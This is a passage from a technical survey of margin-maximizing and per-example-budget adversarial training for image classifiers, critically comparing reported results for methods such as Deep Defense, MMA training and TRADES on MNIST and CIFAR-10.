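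| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance, relative to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 times |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 times |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 times |

Two images of different classes can each have a margin of half the distance between them without their regions overlapping. Test images were also more than twice the budget away from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues excluded a few very noisy examples and concluded that robust classifiers exist for these datasets at the usual budgets.

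A rule that gives each image the label of its nearest training image is robust on the training images. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer network can implement a rule of this kind and be robust on the whole sample, using one unit that computes an $\ell_\infty$ distance for each training example. But this only memorizes the training set. Even if a new image is far from every training image of another class, it can be farther still from those of its own class, and the rule then mislabels it.

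*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can be hard to learn even when the classes are separated. For any number of training examples, there is a family of data distributions on which every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy. Yet for each distribution in the family, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy, and an accurate classifier is easy to learn.

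A simplified example shows how classes can be far apart and still be hard to classify robustly from limited data. Let each input have 30 coordinates equal to $\pm 1$, and give each of the roughly one billion sign patterns a random but fixed label. A final coordinate also encodes the label, as $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. The classes are at least 2 apart in $\ell_\infty$, and the final coordinate alone gives perfect accuracy on clean inputs. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can set that coordinate to zero, leaving only the sign pattern to identify the label. A classifier that stored the whole table of labels would be fully robust at this budget, but 50,000 training examples cover at most 0.005% of the table, so under this attack any learner must guess on nearly all new inputs. Images probably have more regular structure than a random table, but the distances between classes don't measure how much of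 that structure a network can learn from the available examples.

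## Training experiments with linearized losses

Between 2017 and 2019, three groups trained networks with losses based on linear approximations of the margin and compared them with conventionally trained networks. Matyasko and Chau tested their objective on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Elsayed and colleagues used the same two datasets and also trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. Yan and colleagues tested Deep Defense, designed to resist attacks, and later Adversarial Margin Maximization, designed to improve accuracy on clean images. The new losses usually improved accuracy, most clearly when training labels were wrong or scarce. The networks also withstood the attacks of the time better, though it is harder to tell how much their true margins grew.

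### Wrong and scarce labels

Elsayed and colleagues corrupted the labels of MNIST training images. With 80% label noise, their margin loss gave 96.4% accuracy on test images, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy, which is about two fifths fewer errors. The margin loss also did better than conventional losses when the researchers trained on small subsets of the data.

Yan and colleagues ran similar tests in 2019 with a small fully connected network, giving random labels to 55,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Test error stayed below 10% with their margin term but rose above 40% without it. A random label is correct one time in ten, so about 82% of the labels were wrong, close to the noise level in the other experiment. Yet the conventional network in that experiment had an error rate of about 6%. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the network and on how robust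 the baseline already is to label noise.

With correct labels, a network trained with the margin term on only 20,000 images had an error of 1.54%, compared with 1.81% for a conventional network trained on all 60,000. Yan and colleagues also tested their own implementation of the loss from Elsayed and colleagues. It performed well with noisy labels, but consistently less well than Yan and colleagues' method.

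A margin term could plausibly help with noisy labels because a network fits a mislabeled image by bending the boundary tightly around it, which leaves correctly labeled neighbors with small margins. These tests measured only accuracy, so they can't confirm that explanation. In all of Elsayed and colleagues' tests, networks with the margin loss at every layer did better than those with it only at the input. Only the input term estimates an input-space margin, so that margin alone can't explain the best results.

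### Accuracy with complete training sets

Yan and colleagues' 2019 experiments covered 24 combinations of dataset and network. In all of them, the margin term lowered the test error and increased the average length of the perturbations that DeepFool needed to change the network's prediction.

| Dataset | Networks | Drop in error (percentage points) | Growth in average DeepFool length |
|---|---|---|---|
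| MNIST | 3 | 0.08 to 0.89 | 2.1 to 2.5 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0.14 to 1.06 | 1.4 to 2.2 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.16 to 3.26 | 1.8 to 3.2 times |
| SVHN | 6 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 1.9 to 2.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 1.6 to 2.1 times |

Many of the accuracy gains are small. With 10,000 test images, an error rate near 6% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a drop of 0.14 points could easily be chance. A drop in all 24 cases is much harder to explain by chance. However, most of the larger networks started from trained reference models and then trained for more epochs with the margin term, so part of the gain may come from the additional training.

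Larger increases in perturbation length also didn't reliably come with larger gains in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the largest increase in length, 3.2 times, came with a drop in error of only 0.24 points. The largest drop in error, 3.26 points, came with the smallest increase in length, 1.75 times.

The results depended heavily on which examples the margin term favored. On MNIST, maximizing the average distance raised the fully connected network's error from 1.79% to 2.26%. Applying the exponential, which gives more weight to examples near the boundary, lowered the error to 0.94%. Also restricting the term to the shortest perturbations in each batch lowered it to 0.90%. Keeping distant examples from dominating the average therefore gave almost all of the benefit, even without selecting examples.

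The two approaches slow training by very different amounts. Elsayed and colleagues report that their method increased training time by 20% to 60%, with each step on ImageNet taking about 1.6 times as long. Adversarial Margin Maximization took 6 to 14 times as long per epoch as ordinary training and used 2 to 4 times as much GPU memory, because it runs DeepFool for up to six steps and differentiates through all of them. For large problems, Yan and colleagues recommend training a network conventionally first and adding the margin term only for a shorter final stage.

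### The fast gradient sign method

Elsayed and colleagues measured resistance to attack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and an iterated form of it. FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015, changes every coordinate of the input by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* describes this as the linearized version of maximizing the loss within the budget. If the loss were linear in the input, no other $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of the same size would raise it more. The iterated form takes repeated smaller steps, like PGD without the random starting point.

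FGSM relies on the same approximation as the linearized distance. With two classes, the linear approximation predicts that FGSM lowers the logit margin $g$ by $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x g\|_1$, so the attack should succeed exactly when the linearized $\ell_\infty$ distance is smaller than $\epsilon$. Testing a margin-trained network with FGSM therefore nearly checks the same quantity that training increased. The test is only partly circular, because FGSM evaluates the real network at the perturbed input. Any success is thus a genuine adversarial example, but a failure is much weaker evidence of robustness.

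Suppose a perturbation $(a, b)$ changes the logit margin to $1 - a/2 - b^3$. At the clean input, the slope is $-1/2$ in the first coordinate and zero in the second, so FGSM moves only the first and needs a perturbation of size 2 to reach the boundary. The linearized distance is also 2. But raising both coordinates by about 0.84 reaches the boundary, so the true $\ell_\infty$ margin is less than half of either estimate. Repeating the FGSM step doesn't help, because the slope in the second coordinate stays at zero until that coordinate changes, but PGD's random start usually changes it.

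On MNIST, Elsayed and colleagues ran black-box attacks, which compute perturbations on one network and apply them to another. Under attack, networks trained with the margin loss were more accurate than common baselines by up to 21 percentage points on MNIST and 14 on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they report a white-box FGSM attack, which uses the gradient of the network being attacked. Accuracy under this attack was 44% with the margin loss and 33% without it.

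These results are good evidence that the margin-trained networks resisted one-step and transferred attacks better. They are weaker evidence about the margin, because a transferred perturbation follows another network's boundary and may miss a much closer adversarial example. FGSM also takes only one step, so it cannot correct a poor direction. Iterated FGSM is stronger, but Elsayed and colleagues used neither a minimum-norm attack nor a gradient-free one. AutoAttack, which includes both, appeared two years later, and Brooks and colleagues used it in 2025 to test a version of this loss.

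### What a linearized distance of 100 can mean

In an appendix, Elsayed and colleagues report an average linearized distance on CIFAR-10 of about 100 for the margin-trained network and 70 for the conventional one. Whether these averages could be real $\ell_2$ margins depends on the scale of the inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. If they run from 0 to 1, no two images can be more than $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, apart in $\ell_2$, so neither average could be a real margin. If they run from 0 to 255, the averages correspond to 0.39 and 0.27 on the 0-to-1 scale, which would be plausible.

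Even on a plausible scale, the increase of roughly 40% is in the distance estimate that the training objective uses. A few inputs where the score is nearly flat can also inflate the average. For the score $4 - x^4$ in the earlier example, the linearized distance at one input was about 1,000 when the true distance was 1.3. An error that large in one example out of a hundred would add about 10 to the average.

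Scale also complicates the results for Deep Defense. Before Deep Defense training, the average DeepFool perturbation on ImageNet for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had an $\ell_2$ length of 0.29, or 0.298% of the image's length. For an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), the figures were 0.69 and 0.163%. These figures imply a typical image length of about 97 for AlexNet and 423 for ResNet-18, although both networks classified the same dataset. Their inputs were evidently on different scales, so the larger absolute length for ResNet-18 doesn't mean that it was more robust. Comparing the same network before and after training avoids this problem.

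### Deep Defense under fixed budgets

Deep Defense starts from a trained network and continues training with the DeepFool term. Yan and colleagues applied it to two networks each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and clean accuracy rose slightly in all six cases. For the FGSM tests, they chose each perturbation budget so that the Deep Defense network classified 50% of the images correctly. At these budgets, the original fully connected MNIST network classified only 3.3% correctly. The differences were much smaller on ImageNet, where the original AlexNet classified 46.1% correctly and the original ResNet-18 41.7%.

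The experiments also included PGD, a stronger test, on the four smaller networks, with perturbations limited to 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The adversarial training in this comparison used a fixed set of DeepFool examples.

| Network | Original | Adversarial training on fixed examples | Deep Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.2% | 4.1% | 33.2% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 26.2% | 50.7% | 64.5% |
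| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 21.3% | 27.1% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 34.4% | 45.5% | 51.1% |

The improvement is substantial, and it carries over to an attack not used in training. But the baseline was weak even for 2018. It used a fixed set of adversarial examples, which become outdated as the network changes, and Mądry and colleagues had already proposed computing new PGD examples throughout training. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget was also small. If color values run from 0 to 1, it equals about 2.6/255, a third of the usual 8/255, which explains how an undefended network could keep 34% accuracy.

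Yan and colleagues also compared Deep Defense with training on FGSM examples computed during training. Deep Defense did better in most cases, and combining the two did better still. The DeepFool term therefore seems to be a useful addition to adversarial training, at least to the FGSM version.

### Did the shortest perturbations get longer?

Average perturbation length is a closer measure of the margin than accuracy at one perturbation budget, but most of these experiments measured it with DeepFool. Deep Defense also trains networks to lengthen DeepFool's perturbations, so its training and evaluation use the same attack. The Carlini and Wagner attack provides a check because it searches for a small successful perturbation by numerical optimization and doesn't depend on DeepFool's sequence of linear steps.

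Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, used both attacks to retest their 2017 margin method on MNIST as a baseline for a newer defense. They averaged over ten training runs and limited each DeepFool step to a length of 0.1, which prevents a single step from going far past the boundary. The table combines their results with those for Deep Defense. Lengths in the first two rows are fractions of the image's $\ell_2$ length, and the rest are absolute.

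| Training method | Network | DeepFool length | Carlini–Wagner length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matyasko and Chau | MNIST, fully connected | 0.131 → 0.262 (2.00 times) | 0.124 → 0.230 (1.85 times) |
| Matyasko and Chau | MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.157 → 0.248 (1.58 times) | 0.148 → 0.225 (1.52 times) |
| Deep Defense | MNIST, fully connected | 0.81 → 1.64 (2.02 times) | 0.84 → 1.58 (1.88 times) |
| Deep Defense | MNIST, LeNet | 1.48 → 2.05 (1.39 times) | 1.40 → 1.84 (1.31 times) |
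| Deep Defense | CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.18 → 0.36 (2.00 times) | 0.29 → 0.47 (1.62 times) |
| Deep Defense | CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 0.30 → 0.40 (1.33 times) | 0.41 → 0.50 (1.22 times) |

The lengths grew under both attacks, but in all six cases they grew less under Carlini and Wagner's. This would be expected if training lengthened DeepFool's path somewhat more than it moved the boundary. Most of the increase remains under Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the true margins probably grew too, but this isn't proof because both attacks give only upper bounds on them.

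The CIFAR-10 rows show how loose such bounds can be. For the original small convolutional network, Carlini and Wagner's attack returned perturbations about 60% longer on average than DeepFool's, so the supposedly stronger attack was far from the minimum in this setup. These measurements don't show how far DeepFool was from the minimum.

Other defenses of the time also achieved much of the increase. On the fully connected MNIST network, adversarial training with FGSM raised the Carlini–Wagner length from 0.124 to 0.210. Virtual adversarial training, which penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities under small perturbations, raised it to 0.215. The margin method reached 0.230, about 7% more than virtual adversarial training. Both methods had a clean error of 0.84%, compared with 1.46% for the network with no defense. On LeNet-5, the margin method's advantage over virtual adversarial training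 was 15%. Matyasko and Chau did not include adversarial training with PGD in this comparison.

People also labeled adversarial images, which gives some evidence that doesn't depend on how short a perturbation an attack can find. The attack continued past the boundary until the network was as confident in the wrong class as it had been in the right one. For the conventional fully connected network, people agreed with the wrong class for only 0.6% of the images. This rose to 19% after adversarial training with FGSM and 60% after margin training, and it was 82% for LeNet-5 after margin training. In most cases, then, this attack had to change the digit people saw before the margin-trained network became confident in another class. Perturbations that only just cross the boundary, where the network is less confident, may still be invisible to people, and these determine the margin.

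## Training experiments with per-example budgets

Ding and colleagues tested MMA training, which uses per-example budgets, mainly on CIFAR-10 and compared it with adversarial training at a range of fixed budgets. Other researchers set per-example budgets by much simpler rules, usually to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

### MMA training against fixed budgets

For the $\ell_\infty$ comparison on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues used 32 models. Sixteen came from adversarial training at eight budgets between 4/255 and 32/255, and in eight of these models the budget grew gradually from zero during training. Twelve came from MMA training, covering every combination of three thresholds, two random seeds, and the presence or absence of the extra loss on clean images. The other four were a conventional network, two ensembles and a network published by Mądry and colleagues.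 The networks that Ding and colleagues trained themselves all used WideResNet-28-4, a residual network with 28 layers and four times the basic width.

Every model was attacked with PGD ten times at each test budget, with 100 steps and a new random start each time. Half of the runs maximized cross-entropy and half attacked the logit margin. The perturbations computed on the other 31 models were also applied, making 320 attacks per model at each budget. An image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails. This is a far harder test than the FGSM attacks that Elsayed and colleagues used to test their linearized loss.

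Because the area under the curve of robust accuracy is the mean margin, these results also give an estimate of it. Joining the measured points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule) gives, in units of 1/255,

$$\bar d \approx 4\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\rho(0) + \rho(4) + \rho(8) + \dots + \rho(28) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(32)\right),$$

where each $\rho$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. The estimate caps every margin at 32/255 and inherits any failures of the attacks. The table lists accuracies in percent at five of the eight budgets, with the mean margin in the last column. TRADES is a fixed-budget method explained below.

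| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Mean margin (1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 33.6 | 22.7 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Fixed budget of 24/255 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| Budget growing to 24/255 | 58.4 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 23.8 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
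| MMA, threshold of 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 18.9 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 9.3 |

The MMA network and the one trained at 8/255 have nearly the same clean accuracy, so they can be compared fairly. At 8/255 the MMA network is ahead by 0.7 percentage points, but this is not a clear advantage because the same training with another random seed reached only 45.9%. At 4/255 the MMA network is 2.9 points behind. Almost all of its gain in mean margin comes from budgets of 12/255 and above, where it leads by up to 6.6 points.

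MMA training does much better than training with a large fixed budget. A fixed budget of 16/255 gives about the same mean margin, but clean accuracy is more than 15 points lower. MMA training is also less sensitive to its threshold than fixed-budget training is to its budget. Raising the MMA threshold from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4%, whereas raising the fixed budget from 12/255 to 20/255 lowered it from 77.9% to 61.1%. Fixed-budget training failed at 24/255.

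The failed runs also show a weakness in using the mean margin as a goal. With fixed budgets of 28/255 and 32/255, accuracy was exactly 10% at every test budget, as it would be for a network that gives every image the same label. No perturbation can change such a network's prediction, so the tenth of images it classifies correctly have infinite margins, and without a cap the mean margin would be infinite too.

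The advantage of MMA training over fixed budgets varied with the norm and the dataset. For $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on 1,000 test images. The average successful perturbation had length 1.03 after MMA training with a threshold of 2, and 1.01 after adversarial training with a budget of 1. Clean accuracy was about 84% for both, so a well-chosen fixed budget did about as well. For $\ell_2$ on MNIST, MMA training with a threshold of 6 beat a fixed budget of 3, with 97.7% clean accuracy against 96.8% and an average perturbation length of 2.76 against 2.54. For $\ell_\infty$ on MNIST, a shared budget that grew gradually to 0.45 matched MMA training. Ding and colleagues suspect that this task is too easy to need a separate budget for each image.

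### When the size of the attack is unknown

Ding and colleagues conclude that MMA training is the better choice when the defender doesn't know how large the perturbations will be. We can test this with the mean margin, because if every attack size between 0 and 32/255 is equally likely, the expected accuracy is the capped mean margin divided by 32/255. By this measure, MMA training (27.7%) beats ordinary adversarial training with a fixed budget of 8/255 (25.3%) but not TRADES (28.9%), which also uses a fixed budget.

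TRADES, which dates from 2019, separates accuracy from robustness in its loss:

$$\ell(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy on the clean image, $p$ is the network's vector of class probabilities, the KL divergence measures how much the perturbation changes those probabilities, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. The second term doesn't use the label, so it only penalizes changes in the prediction within the budget.

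At 8/255, the TRADES network fails on 47.1% of the images: it misclassifies 15.1% even without an attack, and another 32.0% lie too close to the decision boundary. The MMA network misclassifies 15.6% without an attack, and another 37.2% lie too close to its boundary. MMA training is more accurate only at 16/255 and above, by at most 1.8 percentage points, while TRADES is more accurate by about 6 points at 4/255 and 8/255. Large attacks would therefore have to be much more common than small ones for MMA training to be more accurate overall.

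However, the two networks probably differ greatly in size. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network but don't state its architecture. *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing* (Li and Spratling, 2023) compares its method with published TRADES results for WideResNet-34-10, which has about eight times as many weights as WideResNet-28-4.

A larger network can be much more robust, but not always. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, used TRADES to train both ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. The larger network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.1 points higher, which is most of the 5.7-point gap between TRADES and MMA training at 8/255. However, the network that Mądry and colleagues published is also ten times the basic width, and its mean margin in these tests was 8.1/255,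 no better than that of the smaller network trained at the same budget. Ding and colleagues did not train both methods on one architecture, which a fair test would require.

The ranking also depends on including transferred perturbations, which are computed on other networks. With only the direct PGD attacks, the MMA network's mean margin would appear to be 11.3/255, well above the 9.3/255 for TRADES. At 24/255, transferred perturbations cut the MMA network's accuracy from 16.7% to 4.8% but barely affected TRADES, so direct PGD missed many adversarial examples for the MMA network. Ding and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, on 100 test images. It never succeeded where PGD had failed, so this check would not have revealed the missed examples.

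### Simpler rules for setting the budget

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* sets budgets by trial and error instead of searching for the boundary. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman store a budget for every training image and, each time the image is used, run PGD at a slightly larger budget. If the attack fails, they increase the stored budget; if it succeeds, they try the stored budget, keep it if the attack fails there, and otherwise reduce it. They then average the result with the previous value to avoid sudden jumps. Attacks on an untrained network would succeed at any budget and drive all the budgets toward zero, so training begins with about ten epochs at one shared budget.

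They vary the budget because, they argue, regions of radius 8/255 around images of different classes overlap, which would make a single budget impossible to satisfy. This can't be literally true of CIFAR-10's training images, since *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found that those from different classes are at least 54/255 apart. The example given for the overlap is a bird image whose surrounding region contains deer images that are not in the training set. Images that receive small budgets do tend to look ambiguous to people, which fits the weaker claim that some images tolerate less change than others.

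Customized adversarial training (2020) also adapts the label. It adjusts both the size of the perturbation and the target label for each training example.

Friendly adversarial training, also from 2020, changes the number of attack steps, stopping the attack before it pushes the image deep into another class. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes it as a search for milder adversarial examples that can improve accuracy. Stopping early does not necessarily make the perturbations shorter. Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All* (2022), measured the distances between training images and their perturbed versions and found that this method's examples still lay at the edge of the allowed region, as in ordinary adversarial training.

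Yang and Xu's own rule shrinks the region itself. They attach a second classifier to the network's features and train it only on clean images. For each adversarial example, this classifier gives an overshoot $s_i$, which is its highest class probability minus the probability of the true class. The next budget is

$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \min\left\{\epsilon_{\max},\; \frac{m}{s_i}\,\epsilon_i\right\},$$

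where $m$ is the overshoot they allow. Suppose the second classifier gives a perturbed bird a 70% probability of being a deer and 10% of being a bird. The overshoot is 0.6, so with $m = 0.3$ the budget is halved. Yang and Xu raise $m$ from 0.05 to 0.3 in stages, so training starts with mild examples. The budget never exceeds the usual one, about 8/255, so the rule can only protect fragile images, not demand more from robust ones. When they raised the maximum by a quarter, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.9% to 51.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 86.9%.

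Fakorede and colleagues need no extra attack or classifier. They compute the budget from the network's current prediction on the clean image:

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{8}{255}\, e^{\alpha q_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. An image on the boundary gets the usual 8/255. With $\alpha = 0.58$, the smallest possible budget is 4.5/255, for an image that the network misclassifies with complete confidence, and the largest is 14.3/255. A variant uses the spread of the probabilities around that of the true class, and its budgets never fall below 8/255. Under both rules, a confidently classified image close to the boundary would get a large budget.

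### More accuracy or more robustness?

The table compares each rule with the same group's fixed-budget baseline on CIFAR-10, at a test budget of about 8/255. Arrows run from the baseline to the per-example rule, and accuracies are in percent.

| Rule | Network | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD, 1,000 steps | 83.2 → 87.3 | 42.4 → 41.2 |
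| Balaji and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10 | PGD, 1,000 steps | 86.9 → 91.3 | 44.8 → 46.5 |
| Friendly adversarial training | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 84.7 → 88.3 | 43.7 → 43.3 |
| Yang and Xu | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 84.7 → 88.3 | 43.7 → 44.3 |
| Yang and Xu, with TRADES | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 82.0 → 83.6 | 49.2 → 49.8 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 84.1 → 83.8 | 48.0 → 50.0 |
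| Fakorede and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 86.2 → 86.8 | 51.9 → 54.2 |
| Fakorede and colleagues, with TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 84.7 → 86.1 | 53.1 → 54.4 |

In the first four rows, clean accuracy rises by about four points while robust accuracy changes much less. A smaller fixed budget also raises clean accuracy, so such a gain is meaningful only if it beats what a smaller budget would achieve. Balaji and colleagues checked this by training at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255 and plotting clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Their method lay beyond the curve, both with and without the initial period at a shared budget. This is the best evidence from these experiments that per-example budgets improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

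The results for their larger network are less certain. Its accuracy under direct PGD rose by 1.7 points, but its accuracy under perturbations transferred from an independently trained copy fell from 62.8% to 58.2%. If the network had become harder to attack in general, both figures should have risen. On ImageNet, their method raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7% and its accuracy at 8/255 from 49.1% to 54.6%, but lowered its accuracy at 16/255, the budget used to train the baseline, from 35.8% to 22.7%. The ImageNet attacks had to make the network predict one randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing just any error, so the accuracies under attack overstate robustness.

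Yang and Xu's gain of 0.7 points under AutoAttack is too small to count as an improvement in robustness. Their results table lists 47.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD for the ordinary baseline, but a figure in the same paper shows 49.0% for a baseline with the same clean accuracy. The higher number would make the baseline slightly more robust than their method, which scored 48.9%.

Fakorede and colleagues report about two points more robustness under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs, at similar clean accuracy. But they also changed the training schedule, using a shared budget of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and per-example budgets only afterwards.

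Their tests with different values of $\alpha$ help separate the effects of the two changes. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the budgets are almost uniform, all between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255. Yet the larger network's clean accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 86.2% for ordinary adversarial training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly unchanged (51.7% against 51.9%). The gentler start therefore accounts for most of the improvement in clean accuracy. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.58 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points.

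A larger $\alpha$ also raises the average budget, because the network classifies most training images correctly. Training with one larger budget for every image, after the same gentle start, might have worked equally well, but Fakorede and colleagues did not test this. Without the gentle start, their method gained 1.9 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy, much as one would expect from a larger fixed budget.

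The baselines differ by more than most of the gains. Ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 reached 43.7% accuracy under AutoAttack in Yang and Xu's experiments and 48.0% in Fakorede and colleagues', although clean accuracies were within a point. The weaker baseline may have trained for too long. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, describe how robust accuracy on test images declines when adversarial training continues past a certain point. Yang and Xu's per-example budgets gave lower robust accuracy than a well-tuned fixed budget did elsewhere, but their clean accuracy was about four points higher.

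### Can a margin be too large?

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training moves the boundary too far from the data along certain adversarial directions, and they blame this for the loss of clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the same argument, which seems to contradict the idea of maximizing margins.

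Their remedy is a second artificial example that limits how far the boundary can move. *HALO* (2025) describes the construction. Take a training image $x$ and an adversarial perturbation $\delta$, and double it to get the helper example $x + 2\delta$. The helper's label $\tilde y$ is the class that a separate, conventionally trained network assigns to $x + \delta$. As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) explains, the method then adds a term for the helper to the TRADES loss. With weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the loss for one example is

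$$\ell(x, y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda\, \ell(x + 2\delta,\, \tilde y).$$

Suppose $x$ is an image of a bird, $\delta$ has size 8/255, and the conventional network classifies $x + \delta$ as a deer. The TRADES terms train the robust network to predict "bird" out to 8/255, while the helper term trains it to predict "deer" at 16/255, which together place the boundary between those two distances. If the conventional network still classifies $x + \delta$ as a bird, the helper label is also "bird" and the helper term pushes the boundary past 16/255. The method can therefore encourage a larger or smaller margin depending on the image, although every attack uses the same budget.

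Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists their method at 84.9% clean accuracy and 49.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. TRADES on the same architecture reached 82.0% and 49.2% in Yang and Xu's experiments, and 82.7% and 49.0% in Fakorede and colleagues'. Helper examples appear to add two to three points of clean accuracy at equal robustness. With WideResNet-34-10, they gave 86.1% and 51.8%, compared with 84.7% and 53.1% for TRADES, which looks more like trading robustness for clean accuracy. These results come from different research groups, so differences in training may explain part of the gaps. Hameed and Buesser later used similar helper examples to raise the clean accuracy of several other methods, again without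 reducing robust accuracy.

The diagnosis is compatible with margin maximization. A margin is the distance to the boundary in the nearest direction only, so the boundary can be too far away in another direction while the margin is still too small. If the boundary is 6/255 from a bird image in the nearest direction and 40/255 in another, the margin is 6/255. Moving the farther part in to 16/255 leaves the margin unchanged and may return some input space to the deer class.

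Increasing one image's margin can reduce another's. Suppose a bird and a deer lie on a line, 20/255 apart, with the boundary somewhere between them. Their margins add up to 20/255, so the mean is 10/255 wherever the boundary is. A boundary 16/255 from the bird therefore has the same average as one halfway, even though it leaves the deer with only 4/255 and would misclassify a new deer 15/255 from the bird. MMA training doesn't count margin beyond a threshold. With a threshold of 12/255, the margins count as 10/255 each for the halfway boundary, but as 12/255 and 4/255 for the off-center one, so the halfway boundary has the higher average. The threshold removes the reward for excess distance, while a helper example penalizes it. *Robust Alignment* (2026) groups the two methods together as methods that set a lower requirement for images near the boundary, and contrasts them with methods that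 give such images more weight.

Li and Spratling favor giving fragile images more weight. They adversarially trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10, then moved each training image along a PGD direction to see when the prediction changed. The prediction changed within the training budget for about a fifth of the images, and stayed the same at twice the budget for about half. For 14%, moving in that direction never changed the prediction, even at more than 30 times the budget, where people could no longer recognize the images.

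These lengths can exceed the margin, because a closer boundary may lie in another direction. In the extreme cases that Li and Spratling plotted, the loss along the PGD direction was lower than at the clean image, so the attack had moved the image away from misclassification. The measurements show that some very large changes don't alter the network's prediction, but small changes in other directions still could.

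Li and Spratling conclude that training already constrains hard-to-attack images too much, so giving them larger budgets is a mistake. Their method keeps the budget fixed and penalizes changes in the logits, most strongly for the images whose loss rises most under attack. On WideResNet-34-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.1 points over ordinary adversarial training and also raised clean accuracy. Fakorede and colleagues did nearly the opposite, giving larger budgets to the images the network classified most confidently, and gained 2.2 points on the same architecture.

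Neither result shows which images should get more protection. Fakorede and colleagues' gain may come from a larger average budget. Li and Spratling also perturb the network's weights during training, and in their tests on the smaller network this step alone raised accuracy under PGD from 51.8% to 54.7%.

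## Measured margins in standard and robust networks

Accuracy at a few fixed perturbation budgets measures a network's margins only coarsely. Several research groups have instead searched for the nearest point to each image where the prediction changes, and recorded its distance. Like all distances found by attacks, these are upper bounds on the margins. The samples are small, mostly 100 to 1,000 images, and most of the data come from CIFAR-10.

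### Distances before and after adversarial training

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, compared standard and adversarially trained versions of two residual networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. The adversarial training used a budget of 0.5, which they treat as an $\ell_2$ length, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each image $x$ they looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

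$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta)} + \kappa\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

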